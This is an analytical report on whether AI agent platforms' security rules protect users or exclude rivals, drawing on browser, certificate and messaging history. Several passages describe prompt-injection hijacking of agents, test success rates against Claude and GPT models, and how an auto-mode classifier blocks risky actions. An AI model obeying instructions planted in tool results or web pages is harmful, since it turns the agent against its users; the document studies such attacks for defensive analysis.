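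Anthropic has moved furthest away from asking users for approval. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In this mode, a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

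Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents evidence that this default is stronger in practice, even though it has fewer approval steps. Users had been approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The company then paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one.

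| Who checked the command | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either one | 943 (89.6%) |

Adding a human check to the automated one would have stopped only six more commands. People also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also benefits commercially if people accept longer runs without interruptions. But the gap is so large that these problems would have to be severe to reverse it. The result is less informative about other kinds of tool, because a classifier that can detect a command to delete a database may not detect that a polite email to a customer will ruin a negotiation.

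Another of Anthropic's tests provides little evidence of how much auto mode helps, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through text it read, and none succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. With the checks switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so its safeguards made more difference. Both companies have since released newer models.

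On Anthropic's platform for developers who build their own agents, tools from MCP servers wait for approval by default, while the platform's built-in tools run automatically (Anthropic's *Permission policies*). Anthropic's stated reason is that a server might add new tools later. Here the shared format led to more caution, but this is only one product, and the developer can change the setting with one line.

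Google's arrangements are harder to compare. PPC Land (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google announced 13 more connected apps for its Gemini assistant, which already had 41. Google's *Set up your custom MCP server data store* explains that business customers can also connect their own servers. *How to get your MCP server into Google Gemini*, a blog post by the software vendor Tallyfy and so a weaker source, describes three routes for getting a server into Gemini, which have different rules and no "verified" label.

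The claim that large platforms set weak defaults is therefore wrong for several controls. Windows isolates servers even though the standard doesn't require it, and two of the largest chatbot companies require labels that the standard leaves optional. Their approval settings ask people less often than a strict reading of MCP's recommendations would suggest, but only 37.2% of the open-source hosts in Majeed and colleagues' survey had an approval step at all. The descriptions of the platforms' controls come from the companies themselves and would not reveal a flaw like the dialog that hid part of a tool call. Apple and Amazon also have systems that could envelop agent tools, and their defaults may differ.

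### Quality control or a way to exclude rivals?

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways the market could develop. In an "agentic walled garden", a few companies decide which agents and services may deal with each other, much as app stores do now. In a "web of agents", anyone can join and deal with anyone else. The researchers work at Microsoft, which could run a walled garden itself.

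Rothschild and colleagues see benefits in the walled garden. Its owner can keep out fraudulent services, help people find good ones and even insure users against an agent's mistakes. An open web would need other ways of establishing trust, and many companies and governments would have to agree on them. The drawback of walled gardens is that a few owners could take a large share of the profits and limit competition. The paper offers a framework for thinking about these outcomes but no data on which is more likely or how large the benefits would be.

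The platforms' rules reflect both motives. OpenAI bans hidden instructions to the model. It also bans descriptions that push the model to prefer one plugin over another, which protects users and smaller developers. But it requires plugins to offer something ChatGPT doesn't already do, so a safer version of a built-in feature could fail to qualify. Plugins may also sell physical goods but not digital products or subscriptions, a distinction that is hard to explain by safety alone.

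Other rules could serve either safety or commercial control. OpenAI rejects plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to another company's service. This keeps out middlemen who might collect users' data, but it also lets a large service decide whether ChatGPT users can reach it through anyone else. Anthropic bars tools that transfer money, which is a sensible precaution against costly errors but would also leave room for the company to offer payments itself later. The policy contains no evidence that Anthropic made the rule for that second reason.

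The Windows rule that hides MCP bundles is a similar case. It protects users, because Microsoft cannot yet isolate the bundles, but it also steers developers towards Microsoft's own package format, MSIX. One way to judge such a rule is to ask whether a less exclusive one would protect users equally well. If Microsoft later learned to isolate bundles and still hid them, the safety argument for the rule would be much weaker.

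Even neutral rules can favour established companies. Anthropic charges no listing fee and promises one review process with no preferred connectors. But its directory ranks connectors by use, and Anthropic may choose the most useful ones for closer review, which can earn them the "Verified" label. A new connector with better safety controls therefore starts at the bottom of the ranking and may wait a long time for closer review.

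### Can agents get around a closed platform?

Platforms may find it harder to keep users locked in than this suggests. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that AI agents undo much of the lock-in platforms rely on. Connecting two services used to require engineers who understood both data formats and kept the connection working. An agent can now translate between formats automatically. If a platform has no interface for other software, the agent can use its website as a person would, by reading the page and clicking buttons.

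Marro and Torr cite WebArena, a test of how well agents complete tasks on realistic websites. Agents completed 8.87% of the tasks in 2023 and 71.6% by January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. Marro and Torr conclude that closing a platform to outside software brings its owner little benefit, because a good enough agent can do anything a person can do through the screen. Users could then leave a platform without losing their contacts and records, or use several at once.

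They also acknowledge the security risks. People who only supervise an automated system become worse at stepping in when it fails. Agents often act on important data without clear logs, and a malicious web page can trick an agent into giving away a password.

A platform that refuses to provide a proper tool server may also push people towards a method with fewer safety controls. A tool server can give an agent a token that only allows it to read a calendar. An agent that uses the calendar's website through the user's signed-in browser typically has all of the user's permissions, including the power to delete events and invite strangers. The host also cannot look up a label for a button on the website, as it can for a labelled tool. A platform that wants to protect its users therefore has a reason to offer the server.

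The argument is weakest where a platform controls the device. An agent can imitate a person only if the operating system lets it see the screen and press the buttons. A phone maker can give that access to its own assistant and refuse it to others, and a rival can't get around that by improving its model. Many websites also forbid automated access in their terms of service, though Marro and Torr describe the law here as unclear.

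### When can a platform refuse access for security reasons?

European law lets a company refuse access on security grounds if it can justify them. In the *Hilti* case of 1991, a maker of nail guns argued that it had tried to keep customers from using other firms' nails because those nails were unsafe. The court rejected this defense. It held that public authorities enforce product safety, and that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers dangerous.

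The EU's Court of Justice allowed platforms somewhat more control in a February 2025 ruling. Google had refused to let an app for finding car-charging stations work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that such a refusal can be an abuse of a dominant position even if the app could survive without access, but that Google could justify it if access would compromise the platform's integrity or the security of its use.

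The Digital Markets Act sets a duty in advance for the largest platforms. If one of them owns an operating system, it must give other companies free and effective access to the features that its own services use. It may still take measures to protect the system's integrity, as long as they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them.

In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this duty means for Android and AI assistants. The proceedings concern whether rival assistants can use the Android features available to Google's Gemini as effectively as Gemini can. Google objected that further rules could harm users' privacy and security. The objection has some merit, because an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps is a valuable target for attackers. But Gemini is exposed to the same kinds of attack, so a security test for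 every assistant, including Google's, would be much easier to defend as proportionate than a restriction on rivals alone.

The WhatsApp case is closer to envelopment as Eisenmann and colleagues describe it. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had built its own assistant into the app. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business messaging service to bar companies whose main product is an AI chatbot, though a shop could still use AI to answer customers. The Commission opened an investigation under ordinary competition law in December. In February 2026 it told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the change broke the rules, and that it intended to order temporary access for rivals while it investigated. Neither this case nor the Android case had reached a final decision by the end of that month.

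Meta defended the ban mostly on grounds of capacity and competition, and security played little part. It argued that chatbots strained a system designed for other uses, and that people could reach rival assistants in many other ways, such as through app stores and websites. If capacity was the problem, Meta could have limited traffic from all heavy users. Instead, the ban singled out companies that competed with Meta's own assistant.

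## What happened to security when browser makers fought over standards?

Security weakened in some episodes of competition over web standards and improved in others. The web is a useful test of how such competition affects security because browser makers have competed for three decades over formats that anyone could implement, and for much of that time one company's browser had most of the users. Platform owners have long defended bundling on technical grounds. In the 1990s, Microsoft argued that it had to tie its browser to Windows to protect the platform's integrity.

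### Internet Explorer against Navigator

Netscape released its browser, Navigator, in December 1994. Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in July 1995 and included it with every version of Windows from then on. According to the U.S. District Court's 1999 *Findings of Fact* in *United States v. Microsoft*, Navigator's share of browser use fell from more than 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to 36%. By August 1998 the two were almost level.

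Microsoft's executives doubted that giving the browser away would be enough, because many people thought of Navigator and the web as the same thing. According to the copy of the findings published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006), they concentrated on reaching new users through PC makers, which installed software before selling a computer, and internet access providers, which supplied customers with a browser when they signed up. Microsoft offered providers valuable benefits, and many agreed in return to limit their promotion of Navigator.

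| Customers of | Internet Explorer's share, January 1997 | August 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers with no restrictions | About 20% | About 30% |
| All providers | 22% | 49% |
| AOL and CompuServe, which had the strictest restrictions | 22% | 87% |

The three groups started at almost the same level, so improvements to the browser cannot explain why they diverged. But this was not a controlled experiment, and providers that accepted strict terms may have had less experienced customers, who were more likely to keep the browser they received. The judge also accepted that Internet Explorer might not have overtaken Navigator if Microsoft had not improved it. Even so, a difference of 57 percentage points after a year and a half suggests that defaults mattered a lot.

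The judge found that the bundle directly harmed security because, to the extent that Microsoft had mixed browser code into Windows more than it needed to for users' benefit, a virus that entered through Internet Explorer could more easily infect the rest of the computer. The judge called Microsoft's integrity argument "specious". The first two versions of Internet Explorer had been separate programs that users could remove, and the computer scientist Edward Felten wrote a program that removed web browsing from Windows 98 without making it slower or less stable. The judge based the security finding on the software's design rather than a count of infected computers, so it doesn't show how much harm the bundle caused.

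Microsoft also tried to influence how publishers built their sites. By autumn 1997 it had promised 24 major publishers a place on the Windows desktop. In return, they had to promote Internet Explorer over its rivals and use Microsoft technologies such as ActiveX in their sites. Some had to offer content that worked fully only in Internet Explorer. Navigator users could still open these sites, because the web's basic formats remained open, but they got an inferior version. The plan had little effect on browser shares. Few people used the new desktop feature, and the exclusive terms ended within seven months of its launch.

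*Conclusions of Law* (2000), the judge's April ruling as published by the news site Scoop, held that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly, tried to gain another in browsers, and tied its browser to Windows. It rejected the claim of exclusive dealing. In 2001 an appeals court upheld much of the conclusion that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly, reversed the conclusion that it had tried to gain one in browsers, and sent the tying claim back for reconsideration. The case was about competition, and the remedies did not require Microsoft to make a safer browser.

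### Why signatures did not make ActiveX safe

Microsoft's ActiveX and Sun Microsystems' Java applets both let a web page send a small program to a visitor's computer and run it there. The two companies protected users in very different ways.

A Java applet ran in a sandbox that kept it away from the user's files. About a year after ActiveX appeared, Tech Monitor complained that the sandbox stopped applets from saving or printing a user's work. ActiveX programs, called controls, had no such limits. Microsoft relied instead on the publisher's digital signature and the user's agreement to install the control. O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* explains that Internet Explorer checked the signature only when it downloaded a control, which then had unrestricted access. In autumn 1996, the programmer Fred McLain demonstrated the danger with a control named Internet Exploder, which shut down the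 visitor's computer.

Signatures can fail even when the publisher is honest. Hopwood (1997), in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, describes IntraApp, a signed control that let a company's staff start programs by clicking icons on an internal web page. An attacker could misuse it without changing its code:

1. The attacker puts the genuine control on a public web page.
2. The page gives the control a settings file that pairs a harmless-looking icon with a hostile program.
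3. The visitor sees a valid signature, accepts the control and clicks the icon.
4. The control runs the hostile program, just as its author designed it to run any program in its settings.

IntraApp's developer had marked it as safe to start with settings supplied by any web page, so Internet Explorer did not warn the visitor. The marking was only the developer's opinion, and it was wrong. MCP's tool annotations have the same weakness.

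Hopwood did not think Java was secure either. Browser makers handled its security differently, so code that was safe in one browser could cause problems in another. Publishers could also sign applets to give them more access. Developers wanted this because, according to the handbook *Securing Java*, the original sandbox was very restrictive. But each exception made Java more like ActiveX, because it relied on users to decide which publishers to trust.

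### How much was the user's consent worth?

In *A Crawler based Study of Spyware in the Web*, Moshchuk and colleagues (2006) tested what happened when users accepted or refused a browser's security prompts. In 2005 they sent automated browsers to sets of 45,000 web pages and recorded which pages installed spyware, software that spies on users or shows them unwanted ads.

| Browser and date | Pages that installed spyware if the user accepted every prompt | If the user refused every prompt |
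|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer, May 2005 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| Internet Explorer, October 2005, new set of pages | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Firefox, October 2005 | 0.08% | None |

Refusing every prompt in May would have prevented infection from about three-quarters of the harmful pages, but many people accepted the prompts. Datamation reported that some adware firms adopted company names such as "Click Here To Continue". Windows displayed the name prominently in the prompt, and many users thought they had to click "Yes" to finish what they were doing.

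The comparison makes Firefox look safer than it probably was. The researchers tested a recent version of Firefox but ran Internet Explorer on Windows XP without any service packs (large collections of updates). They also visited more sites with Firefox but fewer pages on each site. Attackers had less reason to target Firefox, which had 8% of users, than Internet Explorer, which had 83%.

All 36 harmful pages tried to infect Firefox through a signed Java applet that asked the user for permission to leave the sandbox. The sandbox protected users unless they agreed. The same pages tried an ActiveX attack on visitors who used Internet Explorer.

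### Microsoft tightens its defaults

In August 2004, Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2, which stopped Internet Explorer from running unsigned controls by default, as Andersen and Abella (2004) explain in *Part 5* of Microsoft's guide to the update. Users could also block a publisher permanently and see a list of installed add-ons, including some that had been very hard to find.

The installation prompts changed too. Under the old design, a malicious page could show the same prompt repeatedly until a tired visitor accepted it. Microsoft's *IE in XP SP2 (Part 2)* describes a new bar at the top of the page that told users the browser had blocked something, and the installation prompt appeared only if they clicked it. Doing nothing now meant refusing the control, and a careless click was much less likely to install it.

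The change also affected legitimate websites that relied on the old prompt. Microsoft published a guide for the owners of these sites, *Fine-Tune Your Web Site for Windows XP Service Pack 2*. Most sites could not ignore the new default because so many of their visitors used Internet Explorer.

A study by Microsoft researchers gives some idea of what the update achieved. In *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys*, Yi-Min Wang and colleagues (2006) found 752 web pages in May and June 2005 that exploited flaws in the browser to install software.

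| Version of Windows XP | Attack pages that succeeded, out of 752 |
|---|---|
| Service Pack 1, no later updates | 688 |
| Service Pack 2, no later updates | 204 |
| Service Pack 2, updated to early 2005 | 17 |
| Service Pack 2, fully updated | 0 |

The new prompts cannot explain this fall, because the study counted only attacks that needed no permission. Some of the difference arose because attackers had had longer to find and exploit flaws in Service Pack 1. The figures are better evidence that updates protected users than that prompts did. Even full updates didn't protect users for long, since 26 of the pages began exploiting a newly discovered flaw within days in July 2005.

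Microsoft set the default both times, choosing the weaker design while it was trying to overtake Netscape and the stronger one when most people already used its browser. This is evidence that a dominant company doesn't always weaken controls, although users had waited about eight years for the improvement. Microsoft's reasons are harder to establish, but worms had caused expensive damage to Windows computers, and some users were switching to Firefox because they thought it was safer.

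### Why did HTTPS take two decades to spread?

The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages without encryption, so someone on the same café network can read a page or replace a download with malware. HTTPS prevents this by encrypting the connection and checking that the site holds a valid certificate, a signed file that links a web address to a cryptographic key.

Netscape developed the technology behind HTTPS in the mid-1990s, and HTTPS became a published standard in 2000. For years, few sites used it except to take payments, where the card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default in 2017, and that most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all. Certificates cost money, and even experts found them difficult to install. Most of the benefit went to visitors, who usually could not tell the difference, so site owners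 had little reason to adopt HTTPS before others did. Signed tools for AI agents face a similar barrier to adoption.

Bucknall and colleagues identify three changes that helped to make HTTPS widespread:

- Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, issued certificates free and automated the work of installing them.
- Browsers began to warn users about insecure pages. Chrome labelled HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" from January 2017, and all HTTP pages from July 2018.
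- The US government required every federal website to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

HTTPS use then grew quickly, from 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, according to Google's figures in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Counting page loads gives popular sites more weight, so the share can be high even when many small sites remain insecure.

The changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Federal websites make up a small part of the web, so the requirement probably had less direct effect than the other changes. Warnings and free certificates reinforced each other, because warnings gave site owners a reason to switch and free certificates meant that even a hobbyist could afford to.

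After 2020 progress largely stopped. Some of the remaining sites used HTTP only for a moment before sending the visitor to a secure page. Many of the remaining sites could have switched without much difficulty, but their owners had not paid attention to it. An attacker needs only one insecure connection, so Google changed Chrome's default again. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an insecure public site, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*.

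More than half of page loads were insecure in 2015, so users would soon have learned to ignore a prompt warning them about insecure sites, as with warnings about unsigned tools. By 2025 HTTPS was common enough that the typical user in Google's trial saw fewer than one warning a week. Chrome also avoids repeating the warning for insecure sites a person visits regularly.

The new default does not cover private addresses, such as the one for a home router's settings page. Millions of routers use the same address, so no certificate authority can establish who owns it. The exception is less dangerous than it would be for public sites because an attacker would usually have to be on the same local network to exploit it.

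### Who decides which certificates are valid?

HTTPS protects users only if their browser can recognise a trustworthy certificate. Companies and nonprofits known as certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, each maintain a list of authorities they trust. An authority dropped from a major list cannot stay in business for long, because its customers' sites will show errors to millions of people. Browser makers can therefore raise security across the web without waiting for every site owner to agree.

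Browser makers can also act together to retire old technology. TLS is the encryption protocol behind HTTPS, and its first two versions, 1.0 (1999) and 1.1 (2006), had known weaknesses. A browser maker that dropped them alone would have risked losing users to rivals that still opened the affected sites. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced together that they would stop supporting both versions in 2020. At the time of the announcement, about 1% of connections or fewer used them.

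The removal still blocked access to some government websites with information about COVID-19, so Mozilla temporarily restored the old versions in spring 2020. The internet's standards body formally retired them in March 2021, after the major browsers had moved to drop them.

A harder test of the browser makers' power over certificate authorities had come in 2017, when Google concluded that Symantec, one of the largest, had failed to supervise other companies that issued certificates in its name. Google estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt, while Symantec put the number of improper ones at 127 and called Google's statements exaggerated. Google still set a timetable for Chrome to stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates. Later that year, Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

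Chrome finished withdrawing trust from Symantec's old certificates in October 2018. Mozilla postponed its own final step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used them. A smaller browser had more to lose if those sites stopped working. Google's size therefore helped it enforce a rule that a weaker company might have abandoned, but it also left Symantec little practical chance to appeal.

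Browser makers and certificate authorities set many of their rules together in the CA/Browser Forum. In 2019 Google proposed that the forum cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to just over a year. A shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, and how long a former owner of a web address can hold a valid certificate for it. It also means more frequent renewals. Every browser maker that voted supported the proposal, but most certificate authorities opposed it, so it failed.

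In February 2020 Apple announced that its products would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. Few site owners wanted to lose visitors with iPhones, and certificate authorities could not easily sell separate certificates for Apple users and everyone else. Google and Mozilla soon adopted the same limit.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
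| March 2018 | 825 days | CA/Browser Forum |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple, followed by other browser makers |
| March 2026 | 200 days | CA/Browser Forum, in a 2025 vote |
| March 2027 | 100 days | The same vote |
| March 2029 | 47 days | The same vote |

Apple proposed the 2025 schedule, and no certificate authority voted against it. By then, software could renew certificates automatically on many systems, which weakened the objections. The authorities also knew that browser makers could act without them, so they may have preferred a negotiated timetable to another sudden announcement.

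Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce a real risk, but their benefits are less certain than the steady growth in HTTPS might suggest. Nobody has a reliable count of the attacks they prevented. The drawbacks are easier to see, especially for organisations that must renew certificates manually on old equipment, and those organisations had no vote on the change.

Browser makers still set such rules alone. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting one type of certificate authority key, ECDSA P-256, from 15 March 2027. Owners of affected sites have just over three months to get new certificates, or Chrome users will see a full-page warning. Google presents the change as an urgent step in the web's move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers.

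### Did Manifest V3 make browser extensions safer?

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, such as blocking ads or storing passwords. They can be dangerous because many can read the pages a person visits. Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions, known as Manifest V3, in late 2018 and finished switching off extensions built under the old rules in 2025.

Under the old rules, a content blocker could inspect each request a web page made and decide whether to stop it. If a news page tried to load an image from an advertising company, Chrome would pause the request, send its details to the blocker and wait for its decision. Under Manifest V3, the blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them itself. Extensions also may no longer download and run outside code, which could change their behaviour after Google had reviewed them.

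Google argued that an extension should not need to see all of a user's browsing to block advertisements. It reported in 2019 that 42% of malicious extensions used the old request feature. Many legitimate extensions used it too, so without their rate of use for comparison, the figure doesn't show whether the feature was a sign of danger.

The makers of content blockers objected that a fixed list of rules was less flexible than a program that could examine each request. Raymond Hill, who develops the popular blocker uBlock Origin, released a more limited version for Chrome. The Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that extensions could still watch requests they could no longer stop, so a malicious extension could still spy. Content blockers are a safety control for many users, because they block tracking and malicious advertisements. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising,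 so it had a commercial interest in weaker blockers, whatever its reasons for the change.

In *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024), Pantelaios and Kapravelos converted 517 known malicious extensions to the new format. Only 154 still worked after the conversion, but with further changes, 290 of the 517 (56%) could still do harm. The new rules made existing attacks harder to reuse, but a determined attacker could often adapt. The experiment did not measure whether fewer people suffered attacks.

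The loss to content blockers also seems smaller than their makers feared. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared blockers built under the old and new rules and found no statistically significant loss in their ability to block ads or trackers. But a test on ordinary websites may not show how well blockers work after advertisers redesign their systems to get around fixed rules.

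Google could probably have gained much of the security benefit with a less restrictive change. The ban on downloaded code does not depend on the limits for content blockers. Chrome still lets companies install extensions with the old blocking power on computers they manage, and Firefox supports Manifest V3 while keeping that power for everyone. Google could have kept it for extensions that passed a closer review. That would have cost more and might have let some malicious extensions through, but many people would have kept a safety tool they had chosen.

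### How far does the comparison apply to agents?

The certificate rules worked because a few organisations controlled access to almost every web user. Agent hosts are far more numerous, as Majeed and colleagues' survey showed. A few hosts still have far more users than the rest, so tool authors may have to follow those hosts' rules, much as website owners follow Apple's or Google's. But building a host from an SDK is much easier than building and maintaining a modern browser, so a company can build its own and ignore those rules.

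Browser makers can also test many of their rules exactly. For example, every browser can check whether a certificate lasts more than 398 days and get the same answer. A rule that an agent should ask before a "sensitive" action is harder to test. Sending a customer's address to a delivery company may be routine, but sending it to a stranger could endanger the customer. Two careful hosts could disagree about which calls need approval, and anyone writing a conformance test would have to choose between them.

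The most important difference between browsers and agents is how they treat text. If a web page contains the sentence "ignore the expired certificate", the browser displays the sentence and still rejects the certificate. An agent that reads an instruction in a tool's result may follow it. The web has a related problem, since a carelessly built site can let an attacker's text run as code in a visitor's browser. Web developers can prevent most such attacks by marking the text as data, because browsers follow exact rules about what counts as code. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

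Bucknall and colleagues add that companies frequently update the models behind their agents, so an agent's weaknesses can change within months. Even if the protocol stays the same, an update may make the agent better at refusing hostile instructions, but it can also introduce new weaknesses. A browser maker that fixes a certificate check can run the same test on the next version and expect the same result. But a host company that tests its agent against 1,000 hostile messages can be less sure how the agent will handle the next one, and it may have to start testing again when it changes the model.

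## What happened to security when messaging services were asked to connect?

Browser makers competed over formats that anyone could use, but messaging companies mostly kept theirs private, so a rival had to ask to connect or connect without permission. Companies that refused usually gave security as a reason, but they usually also risked losing customers if they connected.

### AOL against Microsoft

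In July 1999 Microsoft released MSN Messenger, which could also exchange messages with users of AOL Instant Messenger (AIM), the leading service in the United States. AOL blocked it within days. Microsoft changed its program to get around the block, AOL blocked it again, and this went on for weeks.

AOL objected that Microsoft's program asked people for their AIM passwords. The concern was reasonable because people who get used to typing a password into another company's software are easier to trick. But Microsoft needed the passwords only because AOL offered no other way to connect. If the companies' servers had exchanged messages directly, as email servers do, each company could have verified its own users. AOL also had a commercial reason to refuse. It was the large firm in the "pesky little brother" game, trying to change its format faster than Microsoft could copy it.

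AOL's most effective block put its own users at risk. David Auerbach, who worked on Microsoft's messenger, described in *Chat Wars* (2014) how the block relied on a flaw in AIM:

1. AOL's server sent a message that was too long for the space AIM had set aside for it.
2. The extra data overwrote part of the computer's memory, and AIM ran it as code.
3. The code sent a reply to AOL's server.
4. Microsoft's program did not have the flaw, so it could not send the reply, and AOL disconnected it.

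An attacker who managed to send AIM a similar message might have taken over the user's computer. As long as AOL relied on the flaw, it had a reason not to fix it. Someone at Microsoft, posing as an independent consultant, reported the flaw to a security researcher. The warning was accurate, but it also served a commercial purpose. Microsoft gave up on the connection later that year.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took up the issue when AOL merged with Time Warner, a media company that owned cable networks. In January 2001, the FCC approved the merger on the condition that AOL not offer advanced messaging services, such as video chat, over Time Warner's cable lines until it connected with rivals. AOL could get the restriction lifted by adopting an industry standard, signing agreements with competitors, or showing that the market had changed enough to make the condition unnecessary.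 AOL chose to show that the market had changed, and the FCC lifted the condition in August 2003.

The condition never covered ordinary text messages, so it did not test whether AOL could have connected those safely. But in 2002 AOL had let Apple's iChat program connect to AIM under an agreement, which suggests that AOL could accept the risks of outside software when it chose the partner.

### Why did Google leave an open network?

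Google Talk launched in 2005 using XMPP, an open protocol that lets separate services exchange messages, as email providers do. This is called *federation*. From January 2006, a Google user could chat with someone whose account was on a university's or a small company's server.

In early 2013 Google began blocking contact requests from other servers because spammers were using them. It also complained that large rivals benefited from connecting to its service without letting it connect to theirs. Microsoft had just connected its Outlook.com email service to Google Talk, and Google's chief executive, Larry Page, criticised Microsoft for not letting Google do the same. In May 2013 Google introduced Hangouts, which did not connect to other XMPP servers, and gradually moved its users there.

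The spam was real, but Google already filtered email from a huge number of outside servers, so it had other ways to deal with it. Leaving the network also did not improve encryption, since Google could still read messages in Hangouts. The commercial reasons look stronger, because small servers added few people to Google's network and its main competitors ran closed networks.

Google Talk had its own security weakness, because it did not encrypt its connections to other XMPP servers. When many operators began to require encryption between servers in May 2014, their users lost contact with people still on Google Talk. The operators could have stayed connected to Google Talk by leaving encryption optional, but messages to Google users would have remained exposed to anyone monitoring the connection.

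### Apple against Beeper Mini

Apple's iMessage uses *end-to-end encryption*, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. In 2023 a message between an iPhone and an Android phone normally went by SMS, which mobile networks can read. Beeper Mini, an app launched on 5 December 2023, let Android users send encrypted iMessages by imitating Apple's protocol. Apple blocked it three days later. For about two more weeks Beeper repaired the app and Apple blocked it again, and then Beeper stopped trying.

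Apple objected that Beeper used fake credentials, which could let in spam and phishing and expose metadata, such as who contacts whom and when. Apple also had no way to verify that an unauthorised app kept messages encrypted. These objections are serious. Apple limits spam partly by tying accounts to real devices, and spammers could have copied a method for imitating one. Beeper also ran a server that notified phones when a message was waiting, which handled some metadata but did not hold the keys for reading messages.

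Beeper replied that it encrypted conversations that mobile networks could otherwise read. It offered to let others inspect its code and to mark its users' messages so Apple's customers could recognise them. Apple also had a commercial interest in the block. In a 2013 email that became public in a later lawsuit, the Apple executive Craig Federighi argued that iMessage on Android would make it easier for iPhone families to buy their children Android phones.

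Apple and Beeper were both partly right, because they were referring to different conversations. Beeper Mini could only add risk to messages between two iPhones, but it encrypted messages between iPhones and Android phones, which had not been encrypted before. Apple could have kept much of that benefit and reduced the risk by offering a supported connection with its own spam checks.

### What must two encrypted services agree on?

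Suppose Alice and Bob use different encrypted services. Alice's app needs Bob's *public key*, a code that anyone can use to encrypt a message to him. Only the matching private key, which stays on Bob's device, can decrypt it. Within a single service, Alice's app would get the public key from the service's own directory. Now it has to rely on Bob's service too, and if that service is dishonest or an attacker has broken into it, the encryption can fail:

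1. Bob's service gives Alice's app a public key that belongs to the attacker.
2. Alice's app encrypts the message with that key.
3. The attacker decrypts and reads the message, encrypts it again with Bob's real key and sends it on.

Neither Alice nor Bob would notice unless they compared keys in some other way, for example in person.

*Interoperability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Len, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) divides the problem of connecting services into identity, protocols and abuse prevention. Identity is difficult because one service may know Bob by his phone number and another by his email address. Each service also needs to let outsiders check whether a person has an account, and such lookups can expose users even when the service isn't connected to another. In 2025, Gegenhuber and colleagues at the University of Vienna used WhatsApp's lookup system to confirm that about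 3.5 billion accounts existed.

Encryption hides what Alice writes, but the services still need to know where to deliver it. If Bob uses a different service, both companies may learn when she contacted him. Companies also use metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, to catch spammers, since they cannot read the messages. An account that writes to thousands of strangers in an hour is suspicious, but it is harder to spot if its messages arrive through another company's server, mixed with other people's.

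Services also need to cooperate on abuse reports. If Alice threatens Bob, he can send a copy of her message to his service, but he could also have invented it. Some services use *message franking* to detect invented messages. The sender's app attaches a code computed from the message, and the server stamps the code without being able to read the message. If Bob later reports the message, the service can check it against the code. If Alice and Bob use different services, Bob's would receive the report, but only Alice's could close her account. The two services would have to agree on what counts as proof and how much of Bob's report to share.

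Blessing and Anderson (2023) argue in *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* that encrypted services can connect, but only with many new protocols and new procedures for the people who run them. They also point out that two services can both offer end-to-end encryption and still differ in security. Until shortly before they wrote, for example, the Swiss app Threema's end-to-end encryption lacked forward secrecy, which stops someone who steals a current key from using it to read old messages.

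Companies can cite real technical difficulties when they refuse to connect their services. *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (2025) finds that even basic encrypted messaging between services, without group chats or disappearing messages, requires substantial engineering.

### Three ways to connect

| Method | Who can read the messages | What the companies must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge that decrypts in the middle | Sender, recipient and whoever runs the bridge | Little or nothing |
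| A client that speaks both protocols | Sender and recipient | Access to each service, unless the client imitates an approved app |
| A common protocol | Sender and recipient | Encryption, identity, message format and handling of abuse |

A *bridge* receives a message from one service, decrypts it and encrypts it again for the other. It is the easiest of the three to build, but it breaks end-to-end encryption unless the user runs it on their own equipment. In November 2023 the phone maker Nothing released Nothing Chats, which connected Android users to iMessage through another company, Sunbird. The companies advertised end-to-end encryption, but within a day or so outside developers found that the system stored readable messages on a server, and Nothing withdrew the app.

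A client that supports both protocols can keep each service's encryption intact, as Beeper Mini did. But it has to keep up with every change to either service, and each new service requires more code, which is the M × N problem again.

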